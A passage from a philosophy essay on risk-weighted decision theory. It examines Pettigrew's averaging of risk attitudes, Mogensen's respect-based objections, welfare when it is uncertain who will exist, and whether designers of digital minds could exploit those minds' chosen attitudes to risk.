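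Pettigrew's continuity condition excludes maximin and any average that includes it. But it allows the proportional hazards function, and giving that function a 5% weight in the average still lowers the critical ratio from nearly a million to 756.

A group could take the median of its members' risk functions at each probability instead of the average. Five percent of the members could then never outweigh the rest. However, the five bold climbers would also outvote the three cautious ones, so this rule would not give Pettigrew's verdict on the climb.

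People who care about unlikely successes can also dominate the average, which undermines Pettigrew's own use of it. In his model of four possible futures, a donor with k = 1.5 loses about 8.9 million units by helping to prevent extinction, while a risk-neutral donor gains about a billion. The averaged function therefore favours preventing extinction once risk-neutral people have about 0.9% of the weight if everyone else has k = 1.5, or about 1.8% if everyone else has k = 2. Giving cautious people extra weight would change this verdict only if it left risk-neutral people with almost no influence.

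Pettigrew supports his premise about people's attitudes with experiments that find most people to be risk-averse, but he doesn't estimate their risk functions. If everyone's risk function matched Tversky and Kahneman's curve, extended to these tiny probabilities, the donation to prevent extinction would gain about ten times as much value from the happy future as it would lose from the miserable one. People can therefore be risk-averse in most experiments and still give long shots so much weight that his conclusion doesn't follow.

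Kowalczyk and Venkatesh mention two more even-handed methods. One averages all the reasonable attitudes without favouring the cautious ones. The other ranks one option above another only if every reasonable attitude does. Suppose the reasonable attitudes are the power functions from expected utility up to Buchak's limit. In the gamble on digital minds with ε = 1%, the second method then recommends creating the minds at stake ratios below 38 and abstaining above 99, and gives no ranking in between. If all convex functions within the limit are reasonable, it gives no ranking between 0.49 and 99.

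### Averaging attitudes or respecting each person's evaluation

Even if everyone had the same risk function, we would still have to choose between Mogensen's two procedures and apply it either to total welfare or to each person's prospects. Mogensen argues that this choice creates a dilemma for Pettigrew, because respect for people's attitudes supports applying the function to each person's prospects, while an exclusive concern for good outcomes supports applying it to the total.

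His main example distributes the prizes from the Allais choices between Afryea and Beom-seok, the two people in his coin-flip case. A random draw from 100 tickets determines who gets what.

| Ticket | Policy E: Afryea | Policy E: Beom-seok | Policy F: Afryea | Policy F: Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | $1 million | Nothing | $1 million | Nothing |
| 90–99 | $5 million | $1 million | $1 million | $5 million |
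| 100 | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |

In the numerical version, each person's welfare is the square root of their money in millions of dollars, so $1 million is worth 1 and $5 million about 2.24. Both people use r(p) = p², and both prefer F. Afryea values F at 1 and E at 0.992, because F guarantees her $1 million. Beom-seok values F at 0.0224 and E at 0.0121, because F gives him a slightly smaller chance of a much larger prize.

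But whichever ticket comes up, the two policies produce the same total welfare and differ only in who gets which prize. Pettigrew's procedure must therefore rank them equally, whatever risk function it uses. As with the coin flip, anyone who thinks F is better has to care about something other than how good the outcome is. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, uses the same kind of conflict against Buchak's theory of how to distribute goods. He argues that the theory can recommend choices that override unanimous preferences or guarantee a worse distribution.

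Pettigrew replies to Mogensen that we owe the people affected a justification only for our choice of risk function, not for the whole decision. On his view, the correct theory of value fixes the utilities and the evidence fixes the probabilities, but neither fixes the risk function. He thinks using an average of those people's attitudes to risk is enough to justify that choice.

Mogensen replies that a consequentialist who finds several risk functions equally acceptable has no reason to prefer the one that reflects other people's attitudes, so the duty to use it must come from some further idea of respect. Mogensen adds that choosing E when both people want F would seem disrespectful. We could tell them that E was optimal under their shared risk function, but F would also be optimal under that function and under every other one. I find this persuasive against the claim that averaging shows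 respect, though a group might still use an average as a fair way to settle a disagreement.

There is a further problem when it is uncertain who will exist. To value Afryea's prospects from her own point of view, we need to know how well off she would be in every possible outcome. Mogensen argues that if she doesn't exist in one of them, she has no level of welfare there, not even zero. Her risk-weighted expected welfare is then undefined.

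One response is to consider only people who will exist whatever happens. Mogensen finds this reasonable, but it makes respect for risk attitudes almost irrelevant to the long-run future. In a choice between creating digital minds and abstaining, it would exclude all the minds. Another is to assign nonexistence a welfare level of 0. Some philosophers accept this, and it would let a possible digital mind's attitude count against its own creation. Mogensen thinks it incredible that someone who doesn't exist could have any level of welfare.

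We could also value each person's prospects on the assumption that she exists, then apply the risk function again to the possible populations. The following example, which Mogensen credits to Tim L. Williamson, shows a problem with this approach. There are three equally likely states, and everyone uses r(p) = p². A dash means that the person doesn't exist.

| State | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba under plan G | Csaba under plan H |
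|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | – | 1 |

The plans differ only in the third state, where H adds Csaba, whose life is worth living. Under G, each state has a different population, so the rule uses the actual totals of 4, 10 and 10. G is therefore worth 4 + (2/3)² × 6 = 6.67.

Under H, the second and third states contain the same three people, so the rule treats those states as a single event and calculates each person's prospects within it. Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10 or 0, worth 2.5, and Csaba has an even chance of 1 or 0, worth 0.25. The event is worth 5.25, so H is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 1.25 = 4.56. The rule ranks H below G, although H only adds a happy life to G.

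As in Thoma and Weisberg's example of combined outcomes, the error comes from replacing part of a gamble with its own risk-weighted value.

The minds' risk attitudes still have a limited use. If the same digital minds would exist in both the flourishing outcome and the suffering outcome, each one's prospects are well defined once we assume that the developer creates them. She could then use their attitudes to choose between two ways of running them, such as a safe environment and a more exciting one with some risk of misery. She could not use those attitudes to determine whether creating the minds is better than abstaining.

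### Minds whose attitudes a designer sets

Under Buchak's principle, we should choose for another person using their attitude to risk if we know it. A parent can only guess what attitude a child will grow up to have, but the designer of a digital mind might be able to choose its attitude. In Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's example *Earlier or Later?*, a person's choice about when to have a child affects both the child's prospects and the child's attitude to risk.

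If a woman has a child in her turbulent twenties, the child will have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and will grow up risk-averse. If she waits until her stable thirties, she will have a different child, who is certain to have a satisfied life but will grow up risk-seeking. Suppose a very happy life is worth 10, a satisfied life 2 and a very unhappy life −10. The risk-averse child, with the risk function r(p) = p², values the gamble at −5 and would favour the satisfied life. The risk-seeking child, with r(p) = √p, values the gamble at 4.1 and would favour it over the satisfied life.

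If the parent has the first child, then by that child's attitude to risk she should have waited. If she waits, then by the later child's attitude she should have had the first child. She therefore can't decide by using the attitude of whichever child she creates, because she would have to know what she was going to do before she could work out what she ought to do.

She could instead evaluate each option by the attitude of the child who would exist if she took it. The first child's prospects would then be worth −5 and the second's 2, so she should wait. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reject this solution because of a second example, *City or Suburb?*. A child has an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life wherever the family lives. A child raised in a quiet suburb would be slightly better off, whether happy or unhappy, but would become risk-averse, while a different child, raised in the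 city, would become risk-seeking.

Suppose the suburb adds 1 to the value of either life. By each child's own attitude to risk, the suburban child's prospects are worth −9 + 0.25 × 20 = −4 and the city child's are worth 4.1. The rule recommends the city, even though the child there faces the same chances of a slightly worse life. The rule also violates the requirement in Buchak's theory that a chooser use the same risk function for every option.

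A developer of digital minds could exploit the rule on a much larger scale. The earlier gamble with ε = 1%, G = 1 and B = 60 is worth −0.21 with r(p) = p² and 0.39 under risk neutrality. A developer who can choose the minds' attitude to risk can therefore make the gamble acceptable just by making them risk-neutral, without making suffering less likely or less severe.

She would have a reason to change their attitudes even if doing so harmed them. Suppose that making the minds risk-neutral lowers the value of both outcomes by 0.1, so that flourishing is worth 0.9 and suffering −60.1. The plan is then worth 0.29 by the new minds' own attitude, which still beats −0.21. The Risk Principle would not obviously stop her, because she would know their attitudes and could say that she was using them. (The principle does leave open what to do if a known attitude is unreasonable, but risk neutrality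 is clearly within reason.)

This could happen without anyone intending it. Thoma notes that developers usually design artificial agents to maximize the expected value of a given measure of success, which makes the agents risk-neutral about their goals. If developers built digital minds the same way, the minds might be risk-neutral only because that was the standard engineering choice. Their approval of the gamble would then be weak evidence that it was fair to them.

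That attitude also might not apply to their own lives. Mogensen allows that a person may use one risk function for herself and another when deciding for others. Similarly, a digital mind that maximizes expected profit for a client might be very cautious about its own chance of suffering. A developer who wanted to respect its attitude would have to find out how it evaluated risks to itself, not just how it did its job.

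Buchak could amend her principle to ignore any risk attitude that the chooser has deliberately produced, and tell the developer to use the most cautious reasonable attitude instead. That would remove the incentive to design minds that welcome danger. But it would also make a developer who had given her minds a moderate attitude for good reasons ignore what those minds wanted. If the developer instead chose their attitude by asking what risks it would be good for them to accept, she would first need her own view of how much risk is reasonable.
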